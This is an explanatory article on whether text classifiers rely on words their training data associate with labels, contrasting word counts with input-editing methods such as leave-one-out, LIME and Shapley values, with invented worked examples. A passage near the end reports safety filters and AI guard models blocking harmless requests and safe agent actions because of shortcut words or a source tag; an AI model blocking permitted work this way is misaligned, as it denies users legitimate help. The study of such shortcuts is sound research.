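# Does a text classifier use the words that its training data link to a label?

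## What it means for a classifier to use a word

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of categories. One classifier might sort film reviews into positive and negative, and another might sort online comments into toxic and harmless. Modern classifiers learn the task from examples that people have already sorted, without anyone writing down the rules. A classifier can therefore be right nine times in ten without its owners knowing which words it uses.

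The word "performances" appears mostly in favorable film reviews. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) opens with a classifier that learns from phrases such as "strong and exquisite performances" and is then given the phrase "lackluster performances". If the classifier has learned to treat "performances" as a sign of praise, it may well get this phrase wrong. But it could also have learned to rely on "exquisite" and give "performances" no weight. Both outcomes are compatible with the same training reviews, so the reviews alone don't show whether the classifier uses the word.

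### How a text classifier works

*Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes the usual setup for text classification. The training set consists of examples, each with a text and a label, which is the category the text belongs to. The program first cuts each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; in the examples below, every token is a whole word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. For a new text, the trained model produces an output probability for each label. An output of 0.9 for "positive" means that the model rates the text as very likely positive. A cut-off, often 0.5, turns that probability into a decision.

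In the simplest models, the effect of each word is easy to see. Wang and Culotta trained a model on sentences from film reviews that adds up a single weight per word. "Masterpiece" and "enjoyable" got large positive weights, but so did "spielberg", the name of a director whose films tend to get good reviews. "Seagal", the name of an actor known for martial-arts films, counted more heavily against a film than "failure" did. The model plainly uses both names. Most text classifiers are now neural networks, which have no single weight for each word's effect because that effect depends on the words around it.

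### A corpus of 1,000 reviews

An invented corpus of 1,000 film reviews lets us compare methods on a case where the right answer is known. Only two words matter in this example, "great" and "performances". A review is positive with probability 0.9 if it contains "great" and 0.1 if it does not. The model has learned this rule perfectly, so it outputs 0.9 when "great" is present and 0.1 when it is absent, and it ignores "performances".

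| Words in the review | Reviews | Expected positive reviews | Model's output for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "great" and "performances" | 400 | 360 | 0.9 |
| "great" only | 100 | 90 | 0.9 |
| "performances" only | 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| neither | 400 | 40 | 0.1 |

Now count the reviews that contain "performances". There are 500 of them, and the expected share of positive ones is

(400 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1) / 500 = 370 / 500 = 74%.

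Among the 500 reviews without the word, the positive share is (90 + 40) / 500 = 26%. So "performances" looks like a strong sign of a good review, although it played no part in producing the labels and the model doesn't use it. The whole gap arises because "performances" often appears with "great", which is in 400 of the 500 reviews that contain "performances". Whether or not a review contains "performances", the positive share is 90% among reviews with "great" and 10% among reviews without it.

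The model's outputs, like the labels, can correlate with a word that the model ignores. The average output is 0.74 over reviews that contain "performances" and 0.26 over the rest, a gap of 48 percentage points. Someone has to edit a review to see that the model ignores the word. In a review that contains both "performances" and "great", deleting "performances" leaves the output at 0.9, while deleting "great" lowers it to 0.1.

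### Frequency, association and reliance

Discussions of what a classifier has learned often run three facts together.

A word is *frequent* if it occurs in many texts. In the invented corpus, "great" and "performances" each occur in 500 reviews, so frequency does not distinguish them.

A word has an *association* with a label if the label is more common, or less common, among texts that contain the word than among texts in general. Association is a property of the data set, so it exists before anyone trains a model. A rarer word can have a stronger association than a more frequent one. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) tabulates a set of 159,686 online comments in which "black" occurs in 1,123 comments and "gay" in 868. The label "toxic" applies to 57.4% of the comments with "gay", compared with 13.1% of those with "black" and 9.6% of all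 comments.

A trained model *relies on* a word, or uses it, if changing that word while holding everything else fixed changes the model's output on at least one text. The output need not change on every text. For example, a model might output 0.9 whenever a review contains "great" or "superb", and a lower score otherwise. Deleting "great" from a review that contains both words doesn't change the output, but the model still relies on "great" because deleting it from a review without "superb" lowers the score.

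The word "performances" is associated with a label, but the classifier does not rely on it. A classifier can also rely on a word that has no association with either label. Suppose reviewers write "not great" exactly as often as "not bad". Reviews with "not" then split evenly between positive and negative, but a model that classifies both phrases correctly still depends heavily on the word.

Two models trained on the same data can also rely on different patterns in it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Three word patterns were clearly associated with contradiction in the training data, for example "there" or "is" in the first sentence together with "no" or "none" in the second. Editing out the patterns while keeping the meaning lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by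 about 7 to 10 percentage points. RoBERTa's changed by less than 3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Because both models had the same training data, counting words in that data could not have predicted both results.

A classifier is right to use some associations between words and labels. A *spurious correlation* is an association that holds in the training data but is not a sound reason for the label. Whether a word's association is spurious depends on where it comes from, and *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes two sources. An association may come from how people collected the data. For example, if they used a search engine that returns favorable reviews of famous films, the names of those films will be associated with praise. An association may also arise because the word changes what the text means, as "not" does, and then even a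 human reader has to rely on it. Calling a correlation spurious is a judgment about the task and does not show whether a given model relies on the word.

### Measuring and explaining reliance

Deleting "great" and recording the drop from 0.9 to 0.1 is a simple example of *sensitivity analysis*, which measures how a model's output changes when part of its input changes. *Feature attribution* gives every word in a text a score meant to show how much that word contributed to the output. For a review containing "great performances", a correct attribution would credit "great" and not "performances".

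Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, give an example with X-ray images. A cancer center stamps the time on the corner of its images, but a general hospital does not. Most cancer cases come from the center, so the stamp is strongly associated with cancer. A model trained on the pooled images might use the stamp, or it might use the same medical signs as a doctor. An attribution should highlight the stamp only if the model uses it. With natural data, though, nobody knows beforehand which the model uses, so nobody can simply check whether the attribution is correct.

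A good attribution should be *faithful*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, and distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation that highlights both words in "great performances" is plausible, but for the invented model it is half wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who could do so would already understand the model. They also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies and will fail on some input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes checking faithfulness as an open problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so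 they use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

One difficulty with the definition of reliance is that it requires changing a word without specifying what to change it to. Deleting "performances" from "The performances were excellent" leaves "The were excellent", a sentence no reviewer would write. This is an *out-of-distribution input*, one unlike those the model learned from. The model will still produce a number for it, but nothing in training ensures that the number is sensible. If the output drops, the cause could be the missing word or the broken sentence. This problem doesn't affect the invented model, which checks only for "great", but it may affect real models.

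The choice of replacement can also decide the result. Ravuru and Srivastava tested BERT on two collections of film reviews, using patterns made up of words such as "awesome", "excellent" and "worst". Their edits removed the words but kept the sentiment of the review, and they found that BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns they could test. When an edit removed "excellent", BERT probably responded to the praise still in the review. The experiment covered one model and one training run, and it shows that BERT did not need those particular words, but not that it ignores them.

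### Why the difference matters

People usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on texts it has not seen, but this tends to miss reliance on spurious correlations. Wang and Culotta note that the test texts usually come from the same source as the training texts and contain the same correlations. A model that relies on "spielberg" to predict a positive review therefore scores well until it has to classify negative reviews of a Spielberg film.

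People who audit toxicity filters want to know whether a filter penalizes the mere mention of a group. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained on biased data classified the sentence "She makes me happy to be gay" as abusive. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including the OpenAI service that screens ChatGPT. They replaced words for marginalized groups with words for dominant ones, kept the rest of the sentence fixed, and compared the scores. Most of the marginalized groups received higher hate-speech scores than their dominant counterparts. The difference was largest for words referring to LGBTQIA+ people and small for some other groups.

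The same audit shows why error rates alone are a poor guide to which words a classifier uses. Google's service wrongly flagged a great many harmless texts about certain groups, and the auditors expected that swapping in words for Muslims would raise its scores sharply, but it did not seem to. They suggest that other words in those texts, such as "Islam", may have triggered the flags, but they leave the discrepancy unexplained. A developer who took the error rates as proof that the service relied on "Muslim" could have corrected for the wrong word.

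Debugging can also target word patterns that a classifier doesn't use. Ravuru and Srivastava tried correcting a film-review classifier for the word patterns it had turned out not to rely on. Neither of their two correction methods improved accuracy on ordinary reviews, which went from 92.07% to 91.85% with one and 92.04% with the other.

Classifiers also protect other AI systems, for example by screening the requests that people send to chatbots. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found that such filters rely on words tied to the labels in their training data and so reject harmless requests. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a filter of this kind, gives an example. If every training request that mentions "chlorine gas" is labeled "unsafe", a classifier can catch nearly all the harmful ones by that phrase alone, and it will then block students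 and journalists too. *HaloGuard 1.0* therefore matches each harmful category with harmless requests on the same topic and in the same vocabulary. This removes the association from the data, but the trained filter must still be tested to find out whether it relies on the phrase.

Other guards watch AI agents, programs that act through software tools, and block actions that look dangerous. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) examined how such guards respond to a tag that marks text from outside sources. They asked separately whether the tag predicts the label, whether it correlates with the guard's decisions, and whether changing it changes those decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as a guard, blocked safe actions 10.48 percentage points more often when the record contained the tag. But when the researchers reworded the tag in 64 recorded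 steps and left everything else alone, Luna's blocking rate did not change. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked safe actions 74.09 points more often when the record contained the tag, and rewording the tag lowered its blocking rate by 8.33 points across all 64 steps.

Haiku does respond to the wording of the tag, but by far less than the raw gap suggests. Luna's raw gap of 10.48 points did not show how much it responds to the wording, and would have misled someone deciding whether to trust Luna as a guard. The experiment can't rule out an effect of about three points in either direction for Luna. It also tested only the wording of the tag, not the information the tag carries, because the new tag still marked the text as coming from an untrusted source.

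### Three views on how to find the words a model uses

Researchers have taken three approaches to finding out which words a model uses. Some count how often each word occurs with each label in the training data, and expect the model to have learned to use the words with the strongest associations. Others hold that only intervention can settle the question, so they change the input and observe the output. A third group agrees that outputs are what count but objects to testing the model on broken sentences, and argues that an explanation should compare a text only with others like those the model learned from.

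## The view that training data show which words a model uses

The main argument for looking in the training data is that training pushes a classifier toward outputs that match the labels, so any word that helps predict a label is useful to it. In the 1,000 invented film reviews, a rule that calls a review positive whenever it contains "performances" is right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program that minimizes its errors will therefore tend to learn to use the word, whether or not it is a sound reason for the label. In discussing toxicity filters, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) says that unconstrained machine learning systems often learn the simplest associations that predict the labels.

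Counting also takes only one pass over the data and doesn't require access to the model, so an auditor can do it before training, while there is still time to fix the data. It covers every word in the data, including words that nobody would think to test. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, trained simple classifiers on Amazon product reviews and found that "problems" predicted praise. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicted a complaint, because customers mostly mention fit when a part doesn't fit. Someone listing suspicious words by hand would probably have guessed wrong about both words or left them out.

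### The z-score

A percentage alone is a poor measure of association. If a word occurs in a single review and that review happens to be positive, then 100% of the reviews with the word are positive. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistic that takes account of both how lopsided a word's labels are and how often the word occurs:

z = (p(y|w) − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0)/n)

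Here p(y|w) is the share of texts containing the word w that have the label y, p0 is the share we would expect if w carried no information about the label, and n is the number of texts containing w. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation from p0, so z is the observed deviation as a multiple of that size.

For "performances", 74% of 500 reviews are positive and p0 is 0.5:

z = (0.74 − 0.5) / sqrt(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.24 / 0.0224 ≈ 10.7.

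The word that occurs once gets z = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, which is unremarkable.

A much more extreme case comes from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for *natural language inference*. The task is to decide whether the first sentence of a pair entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). With three labels, p0 is 1/3. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, report that 2,368 training pairs containing "nobody" have the label "contradiction" and only 13 have another label. That is 99.5% of 2,381 pairs, so

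z = (0.995 − 0.333) / sqrt(0.333 × 0.667 / 2,381) ≈ 68.

Gardner and colleagues ran the test on all 28,000 or so words in SNLI. With that many tests, some words will score high by luck, so they divided the error rate they would accept, 1%, by the number of words, which sets the threshold at a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times passes if about 57% of its pairs share one label, but a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only about 36%. Many of the highest-scoring words are therefore common ones. "For" and "to" have the highest scores for "neutral", and "there" has the highest for "entailment".

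A high z is strong evidence that an association exists, but the association may be weak. Earlier studies had mostly ranked words by *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), the logarithm of p(y|w) / p(y), where p(y) is the label's overall share. PMI measures the strength of an association and does not depend on n, so it ranks words like "for" low and, without a frequency cut-off, favors words that occur only once.

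### Should a single word ever predict the label?

Gardner and colleagues tie the test to a bolder claim. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, which they call *competency problems*, no word should carry any information about the label by itself. Every association between a single word and a label is therefore spurious, in their view. They reason that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" also appears in negated and sarcastic sentences, and a competent reader judges the whole sentence. A model that learns that "amazing" usually signals praise has learned something about the habits of film reviewers. They grant that this knowledge is useful if the only aim is to sort reviews accurately.

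They also offer a simple model of how such associations arise. Suppose people build a data set from a balanced pool but throw out each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r. Among the remaining examples with "amazing", the positive share is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.2, the share is 0.56 instead of 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 0.56 but raises z, which grows with the square root of n. With 100 examples z is about 1.1, and with 10,000 it is about 11. Even a mild bias in how people build the data will therefore produce a statistically significant association once the data set is large enough. This also limits the test's use for finding suspect words, since most common words will pass it in a very large data set.

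### From counts in the data to claims about models

SNLI has so many of these associations because of how its makers collected it. Crowd workers read a caption and wrote one sentence for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation such as "nobody" or "no", and an entailed sentence by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the captioned photos showed dogs. Patterns like these, which come from the way people produced the data, are called *annotation artifacts*.

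To measure how well the artifacts predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It predicted the right label 67% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have been right 34% of the time. Nobody can tell from one sentence whether it contradicts another, so this classifier must have relied on artifacts.

The researchers then tested three models that saw both sentences. They split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the one-sentence classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best model scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. One would expect a gap if they did, but the hard pairs may also be harder in other ways, and a model can get an easy pair right by sound reasoning, such as inferring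 "animal" from "dog". The experiment compared results on different sentences without changing any words in them, so it could not show which words the models used.

The evidence on toxicity filters is better because researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and early classifiers trained on these data gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The researchers added 4,620 harmless passages containing group names that, like "gay", were over-represented in the toxic comments, and retrained the classifier. As a control, they trained another classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages added instead.

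They tested the classifiers on 77,000 sentences made by inserting different group names into fixed templates. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. It rose from 0.952 to 0.960 with the targeted passages and fell to 0.946 with the random ones. The improvement is small, but it suggests that the imbalance in the data had contributed to the problem. The counts alone could not have shown this without retraining and a test in which only the group name varied. The counts also did not identify the suspect words by themselves, since the researchers had listed 51 group names by hand. Some of those names, such as "atheist" and "feminist", were no more common in toxic comments than elsewhere.

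### Where association and reliance come apart

The argument that a learner will exploit any predictive word is incomplete, because a new word helps a model only if it adds information to the words the model already uses. In the invented corpus, "great" has a z-score of 17.9 and "performances" has a z-score of 10.7, both far above the threshold of 5. But a model that already uses "great" gains nothing from "performances", because 90% of the reviews with "great" are positive whether or not they also contain "performances". The z-scores don't show this overlap because each is calculated for one word separately.

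The reverse also happens, as with the word "not". A second invented corpus puts numbers on that case:

| Words in the review | Reviews | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | 400 | positive |
| "not good" | 100 | negative |
| "bad" | 400 | negative |
| "not bad" | 100 | positive |

"Not" appears in 200 reviews, of which 100 are positive, so its z is 0. "Good" and "bad" each have a z of 13.4 for their own label. A model that ignores "not" can classify at most 80% of the reviews correctly, while a model that uses it can classify them all correctly. Minimizing error therefore favors learning "not", which the counts rule out, even though minimizing error was the reason given for trusting the counts.

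An auditor could count pairs of words instead. All 100 reviews that contain "not good" are negative, which gives a z of 10. But 28,000 words make about 392 million pairs, and negation can involve three or more words. The auditor would eventually have to choose which combinations to count, and could then miss some that nobody thought to test.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians have long known of *suppressor variables*, inputs that predict nothing alone but improve a prediction when combined with others. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves only the brain signal. The best classifier therefore gives the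 two sensors equally large weights, although the second doesn't pick up the brain signal at all.

The weight can be even larger. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the label and the second has 0.04. The best combination reaches 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The word "not" reverses another word instead of subtracting noise, but a count of single inputs also misses its effect, because that effect depends on another input.

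Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, mathematically analyzed a case with two features, one informative and one a suppressor. The best classifier gives the suppressor −c × s1/s2 times the weight of the informative feature, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and s1 and s2 are the amounts of noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If the features share no noise, c is 0 and so is the suppressor's weight. They also calculated the scores that common attribution methods would give the suppressor, and most were not zero.

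Wilming and colleagues count this as a fault because they propose that a feature is important only if it has a statistical association with the label. But the methods are right about what the model relies on, since raising the second sensor's reading while keeping the first one fixed changes the classifier's output. Which kind of importance matters depends on the purpose. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know which sensors pick up the brain signal, and a large weight on the heartbeat sensor would be dangerously misleading. Someone checking whether a toxicity filter reacts to "gay" needs to know whether the word changes the filter's output.

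*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses a nearly identical example to question whether "using a feature" is a clear notion. The model subtracts one sensor's reading from the other's. A stronger heartbeat raises both readings by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the output. The model seems to use the second sensor if the first is held fixed, but not if the first is allowed to move with it. The paper draws a practical warning from this. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure varies with age. A good model will take age into account to interpret blood pressure correctly, and an attribution that highlights age could look like evidence of age discrimination.

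The definition of reliance avoids the ambiguity by holding the other words fixed. This is easy with "not good", where an editor can delete "not" and keep "good". It is less clear how often suppressors matter in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes their effect on explanations as hard to estimate and likely to differ between fields.

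### Eisenstein's objection

Association is also a weak reason to call a correlation spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a data set where both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with positive sentiment. If every association between a word and a label is spurious, then both of these are. Yet changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. A group of reviewers could also easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one that uses "amazing" as a complaint.

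Eisenstein makes the argument precise with a toy language. Each sentence names a food, continues with a phrase like "was" or "was not", and ends with an adjective. Only the last two parts decide the sentiment. If 75% of the sentences about pizza are favorable and 75% of those about sushi are unfavorable, the food predicts the label, even though swapping one food for the other would never change the label. If instead "was" and "was not" each appear in half of the favorable sentences and half of the unfavorable ones, neither the verb phrase nor the adjective predicts the label alone, but together they determine it.

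This tiny language has no single-word associations only if the foods, the negations and the adjectives are all exactly balanced. A real language would need far more such coincidences, so almost every word in a real data set will have some association with the label. Eisenstein concludes that an association is necessary for a spurious correlation but not sufficient. Deciding which associations are spurious also requires knowledge of the task, for example that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on who acted in the film.

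The training data can provide some evidence of which words are genuinely related to a label and which are spurious. Wang and Culotta took each word that their film-review classifier weighted heavily and searched for sentences that used a different word in a similar context. "Under the direction of spielberg" matched "under the direction of kevin", and both sentences were positive, which suggests that the name doesn't matter. "It's refreshing to see a movie that" matched "it's rare to see a movie that", but those sentences had opposite labels. Wang and Culotta used such matches, along with 200 to 300 words that people had already sorted into spurious and genuine, to sort other words with an AUC between 0.66 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. This method reveals more about the labels than a simple count does, but it doesn't show what a model has learned.

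### Counting as a first step

Some recent work still assumes that associations pass from the data into the model. *idSCD* (2026) measures how strongly each of many keywords correlates with each label in a trained model, and uses the full set of correlations as a fingerprint to infer whether a particular data set was part of the training mix. This requires a weaker assumption than an audit does, because a fingerprint can be recognizable even if many of the individual associations did not pass into the model. An auditor who asks about "gay" needs to know whether the model uses that particular word.

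Ravuru and Srivastava use counts only to decide what to test. In MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs with "never" as for pairs without it, so the word is worth testing. Their system asks a language model to propose patterns, including combinations of words, and writes each pattern as a short program that can run on every text. They test a pattern only if it is significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.

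Proposing patterns in this way also helps with a weakness of ranked lists. In a large set of online comments, the ten words with the highest PMI were all insults. An insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic, so the list did not help find unwanted reliance on group names. The proposed patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups marked in the data, missing only "male" and "female".

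Ten patterns from MultiNLI reached the final editing test, which indicated that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Some edits removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for any one pattern. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although the odds of contradiction were ten times as high in pairs with that combination.

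## The view that only changes to the input show which words a model uses

A trained classifier is a fixed function that turns a text into a probability, so anyone who can run it can change one word, keep the rest of the text the same, and see whether the probability changes. The main argument for changing the input is that it directly tests whether the classifier uses the word, which counting words in the training data cannot do.

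### Observing a word and setting it

In the invented corpus, the model's average output is 48 percentage points higher for reviews that contain "performances" than for the rest. If someone edits the 1,000 reviews so that all of them contain the word, the 500 with "great" still get 0.9 and the other 500 still get 0.1, so the average is 0.5. Removing "performances" from every review also gives 0.5. The gap disappears when someone edits the word in or out instead of comparing the reviews as written. Adding "great" to every review gives an average of 0.9, and removing it from every review gives 0.1.

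Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, express the effect of setting a word with the "do" notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

E[f | do(x_i)] = Σ f(x_i, rest) × p(rest)

The sum is over every possible version of the rest of the text, and p(rest) is the same for every value of x_i. Observing x_i instead of setting it would replace p(rest) with p(rest | x_i), the distribution of the rest among texts that have x_i, and "great" would then be more likely when x_i is "performances".

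Causal claims usually need assumptions about the world, and it seems wrong to say that a review's words cause its label when the reviewer's opinion causes the words. Janzing and colleagues reply that only the program matters, and its inputs cause its output however those inputs came about. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, are more cautious, warning that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. The warning applies to anyone who wants to learn from a model what makes people like a film. It matters less to someone asking whether a toxicity filter reacts to "gay", because that person controls everything the filter receives.

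Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, developed measures of influence for cases where inputs are correlated. In their example, a moving company uses a program to help choose whom to hire. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated with each other and with the program's decisions. Whether the program discriminates depends on which of the two it uses. An auditor can find out by changing an applicant's recorded gender and leaving the lifting ability the same. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) gives a similar example with photographs. Cars and bicycles often appear together, so many explanation methods wrongly give the car as a reason why a classifier reported a bicycle.

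The intervention has to be on the input to the trained model. Removing a feature from the training data and retraining shows whether a new model can do without that feature, not whether the old model used it. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) found this by accident in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. Their models represented each word by a list of 50 numbers, and with one standard set of such lists, the models depended heavily on one of the 50. When the researchers removed that number and retrained, the new models depended heavily on another one. Removing both and retraining did not lower accuracy, although the old model had clearly used one of them.

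### Leave-one-out

The simplest experiment of this kind is *leave-one-out*. It removes one word, records the drop in the output, puts the word back and moves on to the next. The score of word i in text x is

a_i = f(x) − f(x without i),

where f is the output probability for the label of interest. For a review that contains both "great" and "performances", the scores are

- "great": 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8
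- "performances": 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.

The method also finds the word "not", which had a z-score of zero in the second invented corpus. If a model outputs 1 for "good" and 0 for "not good", deleting "not" raises the output from 0 to 1, so the word gets a score of −1, the most negative possible.

Li and colleagues applied leave-one-out to three neural networks trained on the same sentences from film reviews. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-probability of the correct label, rather than the plain difference. "Disaster" had an average score of 3.7 in the most accurate network and 0.02 in the least accurate. Part of this gap may come from the formula, because a relative change is larger when the network already gave the correct label a high probability.

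Some words had negative scores, meaning that the network did better without them. One negative review read "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and deleting "revelatory" moved the network toward the right answer. The network had given too much weight to a word of praise in a negative review. Li and colleagues recommend using such cases to find errors.

One way to remove a word is to delete it, which shortens the text and moves the later words up one place. A model that used only the length of a review would then respond to every deletion, although it uses no particular word. Replacing the word's list of numbers with zeros keeps the length the same. So does replacing the word with the unknown-word token, which many models use for words outside their vocabulary, or with the mask token, which models like BERT learn to treat as a blank to fill in. All four methods give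 0.8 and 0 for the invented model, but they can give different scores for a real model, partly because each can produce a text unlike any in the training data.

Rewriting the text is another option. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) considers a program that diagnoses patients from clinical notes. To test whether the hospital's writing style matters, one would need the note that another hospital would have written about a patient with the same diagnosis. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) proposes approximating such a text by having a language model write it or by finding a similar text that already exists. Both methods give the classifier natural sentences, but usually more than one word changes, so the result measures the effect of a concept, such as a restaurant's ambiance, rather than the effect of a single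 word.

Leave-one-out remains in use because it is easy to understand. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies it to large language models, removing one passage at a time from the model's input and measuring how much less likely the model's answer becomes. With n passages, this takes n + 1 runs of the model, which can require far more computation than producing the answer did.

### LIME and gradients

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which removes many random sets of words from a text and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple model with one weight per word, in which versions closer to the original text count for more. For the invented model, the weights are again 0.8 and 0. The paper applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host"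 and "Re", which come from the headers of the posts. "Posting" was in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those had the label "Atheism", so someone counting words in the training data could already have suspected that the classifier used it. LIME added evidence that the classifier had learned to do so. However, if a model's behavior is very irregular even for versions close to the original text, there may be no set of weights, one per word, that describes it well.

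Gradient methods calculate how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a word change very slightly. They need only one backward pass through the network to score every word, but the changes they describe are too small to turn one word into another. They can also miss words that matter, because the output of a confident network may hardly respond to small changes. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) found this lack of response throughout Inception, an image classifier from Google. *Integrated gradients* reduces the problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a reference input, such as all zeros, to the actual one.

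### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out always removes a word from an otherwise complete text. The *Shapley value* also measures what the word adds when other words are missing. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the participants. Here the participants are words and the proceeds are the model's output.

The calculation starts from a function v(S), the output when only the words in the set S are known. The contribution of word i to that set is the difference it makes when it joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This difference can depend on which words are already there. So one puts the words in a random order, adds them one at a time, and notes what each contributes on arrival. The Shapley value is a word's average contribution over all possible orders:

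φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, |S| is the number of words in S, and n is the total number of words. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings in which exactly the words in S come before i.

None of this determines v(S), because a classifier needs a complete input and has to receive something in place of the missing words. The *interventional* Shapley value keeps the words in S and fills in the rest from randomly chosen texts, regardless of which words it has kept. It then averages the outputs. In the invented corpus, half of all reviews contain "great", so the four values of v are:

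| Words kept from the review | How the average arises | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | half of the fill-ins contain "great" | 0.5 |
| "great" | "great" is always present | 0.9 |
| "performances" | half of the fill-ins contain "great" | 0.5 |
| both | the original review | 0.9 |

Among reviews with "performances", 80% also contain "great". The calculation ignores this on purpose and fills in "great" at its overall rate of 50%.

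Two words can be added in two orders. If "great" comes first, it contributes 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and "performances" then adds 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. If "performances" comes first, it contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and "great" then adds 0.4. The averages are 0.4 for "great" and 0 for "performances".

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a shortcut for calculating interventional Shapley values in models that add up weighted features. The Shapley value is β(x − μ), the feature's weight times the difference between its value in this text and its average value. The word "great" raises the output by 0.8 and appears in half the texts, so its Shapley value in a text that contains it is 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

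### Why the scores differ in size

Leave-one-out compares the review with the same review without "great", for which the model outputs 0.1. The interventional Shapley value compares it with an average review, for which the model outputs 0.5, so the scores for the two words add up to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the review is instead compared with one fixed review that contains neither word, the Shapley value of "great" becomes 0.8, the same as its leave-one-out score.

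The size of an interventional Shapley value therefore depends on how common the word is. If 90% of reviews contained "great", the word's Shapley value would fall to 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.08, although the model and the leave-one-out value of 0.8 would stay the same.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, object to this because two features that a model adds together and treats identically can still get different scores if one is more common than the other. Janzing and colleagues find the result reasonable. In their view, the score explains why this output differs from the average, and an unusual value explains more of that difference than a typical one. Both readings are coherent, but they address different questions, so an auditor should not conclude from a score of 0.08 alone that a model hardly uses a word.

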